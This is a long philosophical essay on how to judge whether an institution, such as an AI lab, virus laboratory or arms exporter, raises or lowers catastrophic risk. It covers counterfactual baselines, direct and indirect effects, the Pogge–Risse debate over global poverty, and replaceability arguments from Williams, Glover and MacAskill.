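# Does an institution's existence raise or lower catastrophic risk? Counterfactuals, indirect effects and moral judgement

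## What it means to ask whether an institution raises or lowers catastrophic risk

In 2020 a contributor to an internet forum on rationality and AI safety asked whether the work of OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 that year, would unintentionally increase the existential risk from artificial intelligence. OpenAI had a safety team and restricted access to its models, but it also advanced the technology and drew new people into the field. One participant answered that "increasing" needs a baseline, and that it was not obvious which one to pick. The question of which baseline to use also arises for any other institution that works on something dangerous in order to make it safer, or whose activity changes what other people do. Examples include a laboratory that grows deadly viruses to prepare vaccines and a state that builds weapons to deter an attack.

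Moral philosophers, decision theorists and statisticians have developed tools for questions like this, mostly without such institutions in mind. Using these tools requires defining some terms.

### Catastrophic risk and net impact

*Catastrophic risk* here means the probability of an event that kills or disempowers a large part of humanity, up to extinction. The term is broader than "existential risk", which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reserves for threats to humanity's entire future. A pandemic that killed a third of all people would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Extinction alone does not define the worst cases. Humanity will die out eventually, as *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) points out, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship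 might be about as bad without ending the species. The probabilities below cover the next hundred years.

An institution's *net impact* is the probability of catastrophe with the institution minus the probability in a comparison world, called the *baseline*. A positive net impact means the institution raises risk. For now, the baseline is the world in which nobody founded the institution, though other baselines are possible. If the catastrophe would kill all of the more than eight billion people now alive, even a net impact of one percentage point amounts to over 80 million additional expected deaths.

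Greaves considers three interpretations of these probabilities: the evaluator's own degrees of confidence, the probabilities that the evaluator's evidence supports, and objective chances of the sort Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". For institutions, the probabilities that the evidence supports seem the most usable, because nobody has frequency data on the end of civilisation and a mere report of someone's confidence gives others no reasoning to assess. But people with different evidence can then reach different figures without anyone having made a mistake.

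The subtraction also has to track what the institution causes. Suppose people tend to found safety institutes when danger is already growing. News that an institute has opened is then evidence of high risk, even if the institute lowers it. Comparing the probability of catastrophe *given that* the institute exists with the probability *given that* it does not would wrongly attribute to the institute the danger that led people to found it. Greaves gives a parallel case in which a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and its subjects find out years later. Their expectations for the future collapse on the day of the discovery, but the discovery itself makes nothing worse. She therefore leans, without claiming a conclusive argument, towards what philosophers call counterfactual imaging. In this operation, one supposes the event to be different, leaves in place everything that does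 not depend on it, and follows only what the event would bring about. Assessing an institution's net impact calls for the same operation.

### First-order and second-order effects

The *first-order effect* of an institution is the change in risk from its own acts, with everyone else's conduct held fixed. The *second-order effect* is the change in risk from others acting differently because the institution exists. Some sources call these the "direct" and "indirect" effects.

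| The institution | Everyone else | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| exists | acts as now | 12% |
| does not exist | acts as now | 10% |
| does not exist | acts as they would in its absence | 13% |

The first-order effect is 12 − 10 = +2 points, because the institution's own work is dangerous. The second-order effect is 10 − 13 = −3 points, because its presence leads others to behave more safely. The net impact is 12 − 13 = −1 point, so on these figures the world is slightly safer with the institution.

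This definition counts replacement by others as a second-order effect because it is a change in other people's conduct, though some readers may be used to treating "someone else would have done it" as a remark about the institution itself. The step from 10% to 13% has two parts, both of them changes of this kind. Without the institution, rivals hire its staff and do all of its dangerous work, which raises the risk back to 12%. Governments then drop precautions that they had adopted only because the institution alarmed them, and the risk reaches 13%. A writer who deducted replacement first, and called the remainder the direct effect, would report a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −1. Two people can therefore agree about every row of the table and still disagree about whether the institution's direct effect is harmful.

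Opposing effects are fairly common outside ethics. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) retells the case of a contraceptive pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so it might lower a woman's risk as well as raise it. Pearl observes that the biological effect stays much the same across societies, while the total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant. Something similar plausibly holds for institutions. The direct effect of a laboratory's work on risk may be fairly stable, but the reactions of governments and rivals depend on the politics of the decade, so an estimate of those reactions from one period may be of little use in another.

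The total can also be split another way, because the table leaves out a fourth world, in which the institution exists but everyone else acts as though it did not. Secrecy would produce something like it. Pearl's example is a firm that is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor, and so needs to know what the decision would do without the competitor's reaction. Suppose the risk in this fourth world is 14%. The effect of the institution's own acts is then 14 − 13 = +1 and the effect of others' responses is 12 − 14 = −2, which again add up to −1. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) sets out both ways of dividing a total. In its terms, the table's +2 and −3 are the "total direct effect" and the "pure indirect effect", while +1 and −2 are the "pure direct" and "total indirect" effects. The two divisions differ because the institution's work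 adds two points of risk when rivals hold back, but only one when they are already doing the same work. Neither division is uniquely correct, but an argument that switches between them halfway through will miscount.

No one can check the 10% either. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. Comparing the groups gives the total effect of the workshops on depression. No trial could show how the workshop group would have felt if they had attended but had ended up with the employment they would have had after reading only the booklet, because each person would have to be in two incompatible situations. The 10% world has the same problem, because people in it respond to an institution that doesn't exist, although a successful bluff would come close. The 13% world could at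 least have happened, though no one can run that trial either, because there is only one institution and one history. The net impact is therefore the better-defined target. The split is still useful because two people who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the institution's own effect or about how everyone else responds to it.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

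Knowing an institution's net impact helps us judge whether its existence is good, but does not settle whether anyone should found, fund, join or close it, or whether its founders deserve praise or blame.

Consequentialists, who judge by results, have an established way to evaluate institutions. Pettit (2024) notes in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that we can rank political institutions and organisations by how well they perform overall, just as we rank a person's options. "Global" consequentialists, whose positions Ord surveys in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, go further and assess rules, motives and everything else by the relevant consequences. On such a view, a net impact of −1 makes the institution's existence good as far as catastrophe is concerned, whatever its other effects on people.

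What someone should do depends on the options they have at the time. Suppose a donor could found the institution, which would result in a risk of 12%, or spend the same money on inspectors, which would result in a risk of 11%. If the donor does neither, the risk is 13%. The donor should fund the inspectors, even though founding the institution would be better than doing nothing. Closing an institution today does not bring back the world in which it never existed. If the precautions it provoked are now law and its rivals have settled into safer lines of business, closing it might lower the risk to 10%. Somebody should then close it, even though its existence had made the world safer. A prospective employee only needs to consider the difference that one more person on the staff would make.

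Praise and blame depend on facts that are not in the table, especially what the founders knew and what they were trying to do. If they wanted only money, and their recklessness frightened governments into acting, the net impact may be −1 without the founders deserving any credit. For a related reason, McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, doubts that consequentialism extends beyond acts as easily as its defenders suppose. He finds consequentialist claims about things such as institutions and motives most plausible when read as claims about what there is reason to do. He thinks a consequentialist treatment is implausible for ethical concepts that concern what there is reason to feel, and blame looks like one of these. The person who asked about OpenAI in 2020 added the word "unintentionally" after an objection to the first wording, to make clear that the question was about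 consequences and was not an accusation.

### Judging before and after the event

Founders choose before they know how others will respond, and critics usually write afterwards. An *ex ante* judgement is based on what one could expect when the choice was made, while an *ex post* judgement is based on what happened. The two can disagree about the same institution. Founders who expected nobody to react would have forecast a risk of 14% with their institution and 13% without it. If governments then reacted strongly enough to bring the risk down to 12%, the institution lowered it by one point, although its founders had expected to raise it by one point.

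The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes a case in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies in a freak bus accident. Philosophers who judge acts by their actual consequences must call the purchase wrong, though some call it "blameless wrongdoing". Others judge by the consequences Alice foresaw, or by those she could have foreseen, and these two standards can give different verdicts. When Bob carelessly feeds his children a rotten hamburger, he does not foresee that they will get ill, but he easily could have. An institution's founders may be in Alice's position or in Bob's. Much of the argument about a particular case is over whether a competitor's reaction was a freak accident or something anyone who looked would have foreseen. The survey article *Consequentialism* (2020) reports that most consequentialists judge rightness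 by what the agent can know and foresee.

Judging ex post whether an institution raised or lowered risk takes more than waiting to see whether catastrophe strikes. As Greaves remarks, risk is itself an ex ante notion, even if one defines the catastrophe by its actual results. If the risk this century is 12% in one world and 13% in the other, the chance of escaping catastrophe is 88% or 87%, so a safe century is almost no evidence of which world was the actual one. Hindsight can supply better information about the steps between the institution and the outcome, such as whether rivals copied its work or a legislature passed a law because of it.

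### Consequentialists and those who accept constraints

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. On the best-known version, act consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative would produce a better total. This is a standard for judging acts, and founders don't have to use it to make decisions. They may do better by following sound rules. What counts as a consequence matters for institutions because so much of their impact runs through other people. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone gives a friend steak knives, and the pattern on them unforeseeably reminds her of something horrible her husband did, so she stabs him. Most people would say that she caused the death and the giver did not. A consequentialist could agree, and exclude effects that came about through someone else's voluntary act. In the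 example above, that would leave little but the +2, and the institution would count as harmful. But according to the encyclopedia, no one is known to have developed such a view, and traditional consequentialists count everything that would not have happened without the act, including the full −3.

Other philosophers accept *constraints*, moral limits on what one may do even when doing it would have the best consequences. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Those who accept a constraint against killing the innocent say that the surgeon may not do it, and many would say the same if the killing prevented five other killings. On this view, a founder who must deceive the public, or expose a laboratory's neighbours to a pathogen without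 their consent, cannot justify doing so merely by pointing to a net impact of −1. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, report that some regard constraints as absolute, while others let them give way, especially where that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. An institution whose purpose is to prevent catastrophe will naturally want to claim that exception, but it is unclear whether taking one point off a probability would be enough to qualify. People who accept constraints still count a lower risk of catastrophe as a reason in an institution's favour, often a very strong one. They differ from consequentialists only in holding that some acts can remain wrong in spite of it.

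## Choosing the world to compare with

The claim "this laboratory increases catastrophic risk" is incomplete without a world to compare with, just as "this child is tall" is incomplete without a comparison group. Net impact is the difference in risk between two worlds, so the claim is neither true nor false until someone names the comparison world. Speakers usually have a comparison in mind but rarely state it, and two people who seem to disagree about a laboratory may just be using different comparisons.

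The participant who asked for a baseline in the 2020 forum discussion of OpenAI illustrated the difficulty of choosing one with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. To judge whether MIRI lowers the risk, one could compare the actual world with one in which everyone who works there vanishes, one in which MIRI collapses but its employees find other jobs, one in which another organisation absorbs it, or one in which it keeps its name and staff but its mission shrinks to nothing. The participant separately considered giving MIRI slightly more or slightly less money. The two effects might not be equal and opposite, because losing any current employee could make things worse even if there was nobody left to hire who would make things better.

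The person who started the discussion chose to compare the real world with one that had OpenAI's researchers but not OpenAI. The answer was still unclear, because that world might be safer if most of OpenAI's safety team found money to continue their work elsewhere, but more dangerous if someone less careful pushed ahead with larger models instead.

### How the sign changes

Suppose that the invented institution with a 12% risk of catastrophe is a laboratory, and compare it with three other worlds.

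| Comparison world | Risk there | Net impact of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory and its staff vanish | 11% | +1 point |
| The laboratory is gone and its staff join less careful rivals | 13% | −1 point |
| The laboratory stays but halves its most dangerous work | 9% | +3 points |

The earlier figure of 13% assumes that rivals take over the laboratory's work and governments relax their precautions. If the staff vanish, nobody takes over the work, so the two percentage points of risk that the work adds disappear and 11% remains. Halving the most dangerous work lowers the original 12% to 11%, and if the researchers freed by this cut turn to protective research, they might lower the risk by another two points, to 9%.

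A critic, a defender and a reformer can therefore agree about every fact, even though the critic says the laboratory raises the risk by one point, the defender says it lowers the risk by one point, and the reformer says it raises the risk by three. Absorption by another organisation has no fixed place in the table because the risk depends on who takes over. In the case of the emptied mission, the laboratory would keep its staff away from rivals while doing nothing dangerous. The risk would then be 11% if governments noticed and relaxed. If they did not notice, this would be the world of the successful bluff, where the risk is 10%.

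The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to *found* the laboratory needs to know what its future staff would otherwise do. If they already work for rivals, or soon will, the relevant figure is 13%. If they would otherwise stay in astronomy and finance, the 11% world is closer, because they are absent from the field in that world too. Someone deciding whether to *close* the laboratory needs to know where its trained staff would go now and how likely rivals are to fill the gap. A director or regulator considering *reform* should compare 12% with 9%, and can ignore the worlds without the laboratory unless closure is also an option.

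*Funding* is different because a donor usually controls only a small part of the budget. Suppose the laboratory would spend the next million dollars on larger experiments, which would raise the risk from 12% to 12.1%. The donor should keep the money even if the laboratory as a whole lowers the risk by a percentage point. Conversely, a laboratory that does harm overall may have a safety team short of equipment. A gift restricted to that team could do good, provided management does not respond by moving its own money elsewhere.

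### The dispute over the global economic order

Philosophers have argued over which baseline to use when judging the international economic order. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge claimed that the citizens of affluent countries harm the world's poor by imposing an unjust order on them. He focused on harm because many people who think the rich have only weak duties to help strangers accept a strict duty not to harm them. If the order harms the poor, these people cannot treat poverty as a matter for charity.

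Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, notes that both "harm" and "cause" need a baseline, which can be either an earlier state of the world or the state that would have come about without the supposed cause. Pogge had blamed the World Trade Organization (WTO) for poverty and death on a massive scale. But a world without the WTO could be one with no trade, one with the older GATT trade agreement, or one with a treaty less burdensome to poor countries.

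The historical baseline is the easiest to apply. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Risse uses it to defend the global order. He reports that 75% of the world's population lived on less than the equivalent of a dollar a day in 1820, compared with slightly more than 20% when he wrote, and that average life expectancy rose from 49 years in 1950 to 66 in 1999. By this comparison, the global order has benefited the poor enormously.

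In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge answers with a parallel from the United States in 1845. He argues that even if the share of slaves in the population had been falling, slaves had been eating better, and their owners had become less brutal, their claim to freedom would have been no weaker. Risse agrees about slavery but thinks the global order differs from it, because under slavery the law assigned black people an inferior status, the perpetrators were an identifiable group, and everyone belonged to a single society. Pogge thinks the last two points hold for the global order as well. In response to the first, he imagines a system in which anyone who defaults on a debt may fall into hereditary slavery. This system would single out no race, but improving conditions still would not justify it.

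Pogge's parallel shows that progress does not justify an arrangement if a better one is available. The past is also a poor baseline for net impact because a comparison over time measures everything that changed in those years, not just the institution's effect. If the risk was 8% when the laboratory opened and is 12% today, cheaper equipment and new rivals may account for the whole increase. If the risk had fallen instead, the laboratory could still have been slowing the fall.

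The no-institution baseline avoids this, but Risse argues that it is unusable for the global order. To say how Africa would have developed without European conquest, we would have to know what people who were never born would have done over several centuries. He insists that we know nothing about this, so even a rough estimate is impossible. We can't infer the answer from the wealth of countries that were never conquered, because whatever made a region easy to conquer might also have kept it poor. Political scientists can say something about how Poland would have done outside the European Union by comparing it with similar countries or with its own earlier years, but they have no second world to compare with this one.

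A single laboratory seems closer to the case of Poland, because other laboratories exist and we can see where people go when they leave. But the comparison weakens as the laboratory's influence grows. If most of its rivals learned their methods from it or were founded because of it, they can't show what would have happened without it. The effect of an institution may therefore be hardest to estimate where it matters most.

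Pogge welcomes Risse's scepticism because if nobody can compare the present global order with a world without it, nobody can use that comparison to excuse the order. He compares the present order with a feasible alternative instead. In his view, the poor suffer harm insofar as they are worse off than anyone would be under a just design of the global order. To keep the standard of justice uncontroversial, he requires only that institutions fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible. He believes that minor changes to a few critical rules would avoid most severe poverty.

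Patten's objection is a dilemma about what "just" means. One option is to define it by fair procedures, such as even-handed rules on tariffs and subsidies. If eighteen million people a year died from poverty under the actual rules and only two million would die under fair ones, the actual rules would cause sixteen million deaths a year. Even people who recognise only a duty not to harm would find that hard to dismiss. But Patten does not find that figure credible. Governments routinely neglect their poorest citizens even in countries that benefit from favourable international rules, so much poverty would remain under fair rules, and the rich would not be causing that poverty on this definition.

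The alternative is to define justice by results, so that an order is unjust whenever some feasible order would lift everyone above a minimum. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade under symmetrical rules while some people in Poor remain destitute. Rules that let Poor protect its markets but forbid Rich to do so would lift them all out of destitution. Under this standard, Rich harms Poor by keeping to the symmetrical rules. Now suppose Poor's wealthy citizens could achieve the same result through domestic reforms, but refuse. Rich can fairly complain that it counts as harming Poor only because others are not doing their share. Patten concludes that Pogge has merely relabelled a duty to help as a duty not to harm.

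He adds in a note that the account may become circular. In Pogge's book, the justice of an institution depends partly on whether it causes bad outcomes, so one cannot use a just institution to define "causes". Arguments about dangerous research can be circular in the same way. Someone may say that a laboratory raises risk if it does worse than a responsible laboratory would, and then define a responsible laboratory as one that does not raise risk.

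According to the lecture notes *An Objection to Pogge*, Pogge replies that he never accepted a purely procedural standard. His standard concerns human rights, and it limits the institutional schemes that people may impose on others but does not require them to help. This partly answers the charge of relabelling, since people who impose nothing on anyone would not violate the standard. The reply does not seem to settle the case of Rich and Poor, where either group could remove the deficit and the question is which of them has to.

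Risse says that the global order harms the poor in one respect and deserves credit for great improvements, and that the two claims are consistent. According to Finnin's summary in *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis*, Risse's companion article says the harm lies only in failing to explore ways of helping poor countries build institutions. Risse therefore compares the order with the past when he credits it with improvements, and with a missed opportunity when he says it does harm. He and Pogge agree that the order needs reform and not a revolutionary overthrow, but they still disagree about whether the rich owe the poor assistance or the rectification of an injustice. A similar dispute about whether a laboratory does harm could affect what it owes to the people it endangers, even if everyone agrees on which of its projects to stop.

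### Testing two simple rules

The obvious fixed rule for settling such disputes is to compare an institution with *what would in fact have happened* without it. This rule is right for measuring the difference the institution's existence makes, but it excuses too much as a test of whether the institution behaves acceptably. If the laboratory's staff would otherwise have joined less careful rivals, the laboratory lowers the risk from 13% to 12%. It could let its standards slip until the risk reached 12.9% and still truthfully claim to make the world safer. The more reckless its rivals are, the more danger it can create while still truthfully making that claim.

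The same rule can also be too harsh. Suppose a laboratory takes every precaution it can, and the risk is 12%. It narrowly won its grant over a runner-up that would have done even better work, leaving the risk at 11.5%. The laboratory's net impact is therefore +0.5 percentage points. That is a good reason to say the donor should have chosen the runner-up, but a strange criticism of the people in the laboratory, who could not have done their work any better.

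Another rule is to compare the institution with *the best it could have done*. This rule counts the laboratory at 12.9% as raising risk, because it could have brought the risk down to 9%. But no institution could ever count as lowering risk, because none can do better than its own best option. A perfect institution would score zero, and a laboratory that brought the risk down from 13% to 9.1% would count as raising it by 0.1 percentage points. The philosopher Alastair Norcross describes a rescuer who carries nine people out of a burning building, one at a time, and stops, burned and exhausted, when she could still have saved a tenth person. Few people would call her rescue bad, though it was worse than saving ten.

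This rule excuses an institution for lacking better options. Suppose the laboratory's investors would dismiss any director who cut back the dangerous work. The lowest risk it can achieve may then be 12%, and it scores zero even if the risk would be 11% had nobody founded it. Its founders could have made it immune to criticism under this rule by signing away its freedom at the start.

Norcross himself gives up the search for a single correct baseline. In a passage quoted in Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, he proposes that utilitarianism should rate alternatives only against each other, and he applies this to political systems and pension schemes as well as to acts. Eggleston defends the standard account of harm against him. For estimates of risk, at least, we lose little by following Norcross. We can say that the laboratory is worse than its reformed version and better than its dispersal,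 without calling it simply "harmful".

That still leaves open which alternatives a founder really has. Suppose the staff would otherwise stay out of the field, so the risk without the laboratory is 11%. The founders could open it and run it carefully, which would lower the risk to 9%. But if they opened it, they would in fact give way to commercial pressure after a few years, and the risk would be 12%. Should they open it?

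The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) discusses a case with the same structure. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper. If the professor agrees and does the work, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get weaker comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and then does nothing, which is what she would freely do, the student will get no job. *Possibilists* say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her, while *actualists* say she ought to decline, because the student would actually end up with no job if she agreed.

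Possibilism implies that the founders should open the laboratory, although doing so would lead to the worst of the three results. Actualism implies that they should not, but critics object that it excuses people too easily, since the founders would escape a duty to run a careful laboratory merely because they are disposed to run a careless one. Possibilists can partly address the bad result of their own view by saying that the founders have an unconditional duty to open the laboratory and run it carefully, and a conditional duty not to open it if they will not run it carefully.

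The choice is simpler for outsiders. Even a possibilist can accept that a friend who knows the professor's habits should advise her to decline, because the friend has no control over whether she will do the work. A donor is in the same position as the friend. Unless the donor can attach conditions that hold the founders to their plan, the donor should compare 12% with 11% and disregard the 9% in the founders' proposal.

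### Why a bad founding does not make closure good

Suppose nobody stopped these founders, and the risk of catastrophe is now 12% when it would have been 11% without them. Founding the laboratory was a mistake as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, but closing it now would not necessarily bring the risk back down to 11%.

By now, though, the laboratory has spent years training astronomers as specialists in dangerous research, and rivals would like to hire them. If the laboratory closes, the specialists join less careful rivals, and governments relax because it has gone, the risk rises from 12% to 13%. Founding the laboratory therefore raised the risk by one percentage point, and closing it would raise the risk by another, because closure can't restore the conditions in which the risk would have been 11%.

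In the abstract of *Good and bad actions* (1997), Norcross argues that, strictly speaking, a consequentialist cannot judge an action better or worse than one performed at a different time or by a different person. The founders of a laboratory chose between opening it and leaving its future staff in their old professions, while a regulator today chooses between closing it, reforming it and leaving it alone. Because the alternatives differ, a verdict on one decision does not automatically apply to the other.

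Pogge and Risse disagree, but both separate past from present. Risse remarks that an order with injustice in its history need not be unjust today, just as one with kindness in its history need not be kind. Pogge holds today's citizens responsible only for the recent design of the global order, and thinks its shape before about 1980 has little relevance to what they are doing now. History is still useful as evidence, because a laboratory that abandoned its promises once is more likely to do so again, which affects how much anyone should expect from a promise of reform.

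Closing an institution can sometimes remove the risk that opening it added. If the laboratory opened only last month, its recruits may still be able to return to their old jobs, and it has not yet trained or alarmed anyone else. If its most dangerous asset is a collection of viruses that nobody else holds, closing it and destroying the collection might remove most of the added risk even after many years. A critic who argues that an institution should close because it should never have opened therefore also needs evidence that its effects are still reversible.

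The choice also depends on whether the regulator can enforce reform. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 13% if the laboratory closes, 12% if it continues unchanged and 9% if it halves its dangerous work. A regulator who can enforce that reform should do so. If the regulator can only close the laboratory, and the directors would never reform voluntarily, the laboratory should stay open. Threatening to close it may still be useful, if the directors believe the threat and would rather reform than shut down.

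## "Someone else would have done it"

In several of the comparisons above, rivals take over a laboratory's work when it closes. People who run or work for institutions often defend what they do by saying that someone else would do it anyway. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then prime minister, said that Britain could shut down its defence industry, but that someone else would then supply the arms. In 2014 police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, the foreign secretary, called the origin of the gas "a rather immaterial point", because Hong Kong could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument" and reports that people also used it to defend arms transfers to apartheid South Africa.

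It has three premises:

1. If this institution does not do the work, another will.
2. The outcome will be no better if the other does it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.

If all three are true, the institution does nothing wrong by doing the work. The first two are forecasts about *replaceability*, the extent to which others would do the institution's work if it did not. The third is a moral claim. In the argument, "otherwise" means refusing the work and doing nothing else about it. But an exporter could refuse a sale and also press other exporters for an embargo. Even if making the sale is no worse than refusing it silently, it may be much worse than refusing it and pressing for an embargo.

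Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, a short rebuttal of Blair, objects that consequentialists call an act with bad consequences wrong, whatever anyone else would have done. That misdescribes most consequentialists. Act consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, so they have to consider whether someone else would have done it anyway. The rebuttal has a better point about blame. Suppose some young men meet an old man alone, and one of them is determined to see him robbed. If a companion robs him instead, the old man may end up no worse off, but nobody would think the companion blameless.

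Someone who defends a sale this way may mean that it in fact made no difference, or that the seller had good reason beforehand to expect none. Hammond's remark could mean either. Christensen shows why the distinction matters with the case of an exporter who has good evidence that nobody else is offering the weapons, sells them anyway, and later learns that other suppliers were ready all along. The sale made no difference ex post, but ex ante the exporter had strong reasons not to make it. In another of his cases, the evidence shows that a sale would make no difference, but the official who approves it never looks. Christensen thinks she acts wrongly in a sense, because she should presume that weapons will hurt innocent people until she has checked. *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, on the political philosophy blog *Justice Everywhere*, adds that some exporters intend to sell whether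 or not the sale makes a difference. If they would have sold without a competitor, the competitor is not their reason for selling.

### George the chemist

The best-known attack on judging acts only by the difference they make comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. *Utilitarianism for and against* (Williams, 1973) describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His poor health rules out many jobs. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons.

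The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. He also knows that the post would then go to a man of George's age who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

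Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, should apparently tell George to take the job, and should find the answer obvious. Williams thinks that answer is wrong. He also argues that utilitarians can't reach his conclusion just by counting George's future misery against taking the job. If taking the job is right by utilitarian standards, then feeling guilty about it is irrational by the same standards, so a utilitarian can't consistently let the guilt decide the matter. George also isn't prominent enough for his example to influence many others.

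Williams traces the utilitarian answer to *negative responsibility*. On this doctrine, I am responsible for a worse outcome that I know will follow if I hold back, even if someone else freely brings it about. The other chemist's zeal then determines what George must do. But opposition to these weapons is one of George's commitments, the kind of project around which a person builds a life. Utilitarianism treats it as one satisfaction among many, and requires him to drop it as soon as another man's ambitions make dropping it produce the better outcome. Williams says this turns George into a channel between everyone's projects and the best available result. He calls it an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense", since it separates George from the convictions his actions come from.

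Williams thinks that what others would do sometimes matters. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim kills one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right, though not obviously right, that Jim should do it. He leaves open why the difference between what I do and what others do should count for less here than in George's case. The size and certainty of the benefit are surely part of the reason. Jim would save nineteen people who are standing in front of him, while George can only hope to slow down a research programme.

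Integrity also may not favour refusal. George is committed to his children and to there being fewer such weapons, and taking the job might serve both commitments better. In any case, his integrity gives him a reason that a chemist without his convictions would not have, but that reason has no bearing on how dangerous the laboratory becomes. People within range of its weapons want to know how fast the research goes, and the older chemist may well be right about that.

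### Side effects and the hundred bandits

Jonathan Glover takes up much the same case without relying on integrity. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish version of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, begins with the examples of a weapons scientist and Britain supplying arms to South Africa. Glover worries that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or supervising a gas chamber, since someone else will always be willing to do it. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find the argument very hard to refute.

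Glover separates the argument that someone else would have done it from the claim that one's act makes too *little* difference to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later they feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover answers with a *principle of divisibility*. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still does a fraction of the noticeable harm. If it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of that harm.

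The principle doesn't answer a weapons scientist who argues that someone else would do the job. A bandit who stays at home saves the villagers a hundred beans, but he saves them nothing if another bandit is waiting to take his place. Asking what would happen if everyone took such jobs doesn't help either, because a full description of the case has to include the waiting replacement. Glover therefore turns to side effects.

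The scientist might find useful research elsewhere, but the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. Taking the job would make weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, and refusing it on principle would make it a little less so. An applicant who merely fails to get the job will complain about the shortage of posts instead. If the scientist refuses, he can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to keep up a deception for years, and Glover doubts that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives. The work may also make him disgusted with himself despite his clever reasons for doing it, and he needs some self-respect to act morally at all.

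These are good reasons, but Glover admits that they are not always decisive. For a scientist very like George, with no influence, a large family and no prospect of other work, the side effects may favour taking the job.

### Careers with a waiting replacement

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses replaceability to recommend jobs that many people think are unethical. He imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she would save ten lives a week and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves one more life a week. Alternatively, she could earn $150,000 a year in a lucrative career and give away two thirds of it. If she declined that job, someone else would fill it but would probably donate very little, so nearly all the money she gives would not otherwise have been donated.

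MacAskill then asks whether it is acceptable for the lucrative career to be morally controversial, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If Sophie turns the job down, another engineer will take it and the company will emit at least as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, she may manage to emit slightly less, and the poor receive her donations. Nobody is worse off, so MacAskill compares her with Jim, whose victim would have died anyway. A financial speculator's case is different because she makes different trades than her replacement would have, and so harms different people. MacAskill likens her to someone who diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. She foresees the harm without intending it, and her choice can be justified if she does less damage than her replacement would. If she does as much or more, her donations have to do considerably more good than her trading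 does harm.

MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killing and guarding a concentration camp, because the moral reasons against them are much stronger and a donor with such a job would discredit philanthropy. He can avoid justifying Glover's worst examples only because he does not rely on replaceability alone.

MacAskill answers the objection that such careers harm people with the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. He answers the appeal to integrity with Friedrich Engels, who hated his job in a capitalist firm but kept it to finance Marx. MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George. But many graduates have no deep commitment against the career in question, and a climate campaigner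 who recoils from working for an oil company may be mistaken about what her deeper commitment requires. The examples of Schindler and Engels are persuasive, partly because we know how they ended. Someone who takes such a job today doesn't know whether she will turn out like Schindler or like an ordinary munitions manufacturer.

MacAskill also considers whether idealists would burn out, fail to get the jobs, or pick up their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests joining a community of like-minded people, announcing one's plans publicly, or even signing a legally binding deed to donate. An institution that enters a dangerous field to be the careful one runs a similar risk of corruption, and it is harder to see what legal commitment would hold it to its purpose.

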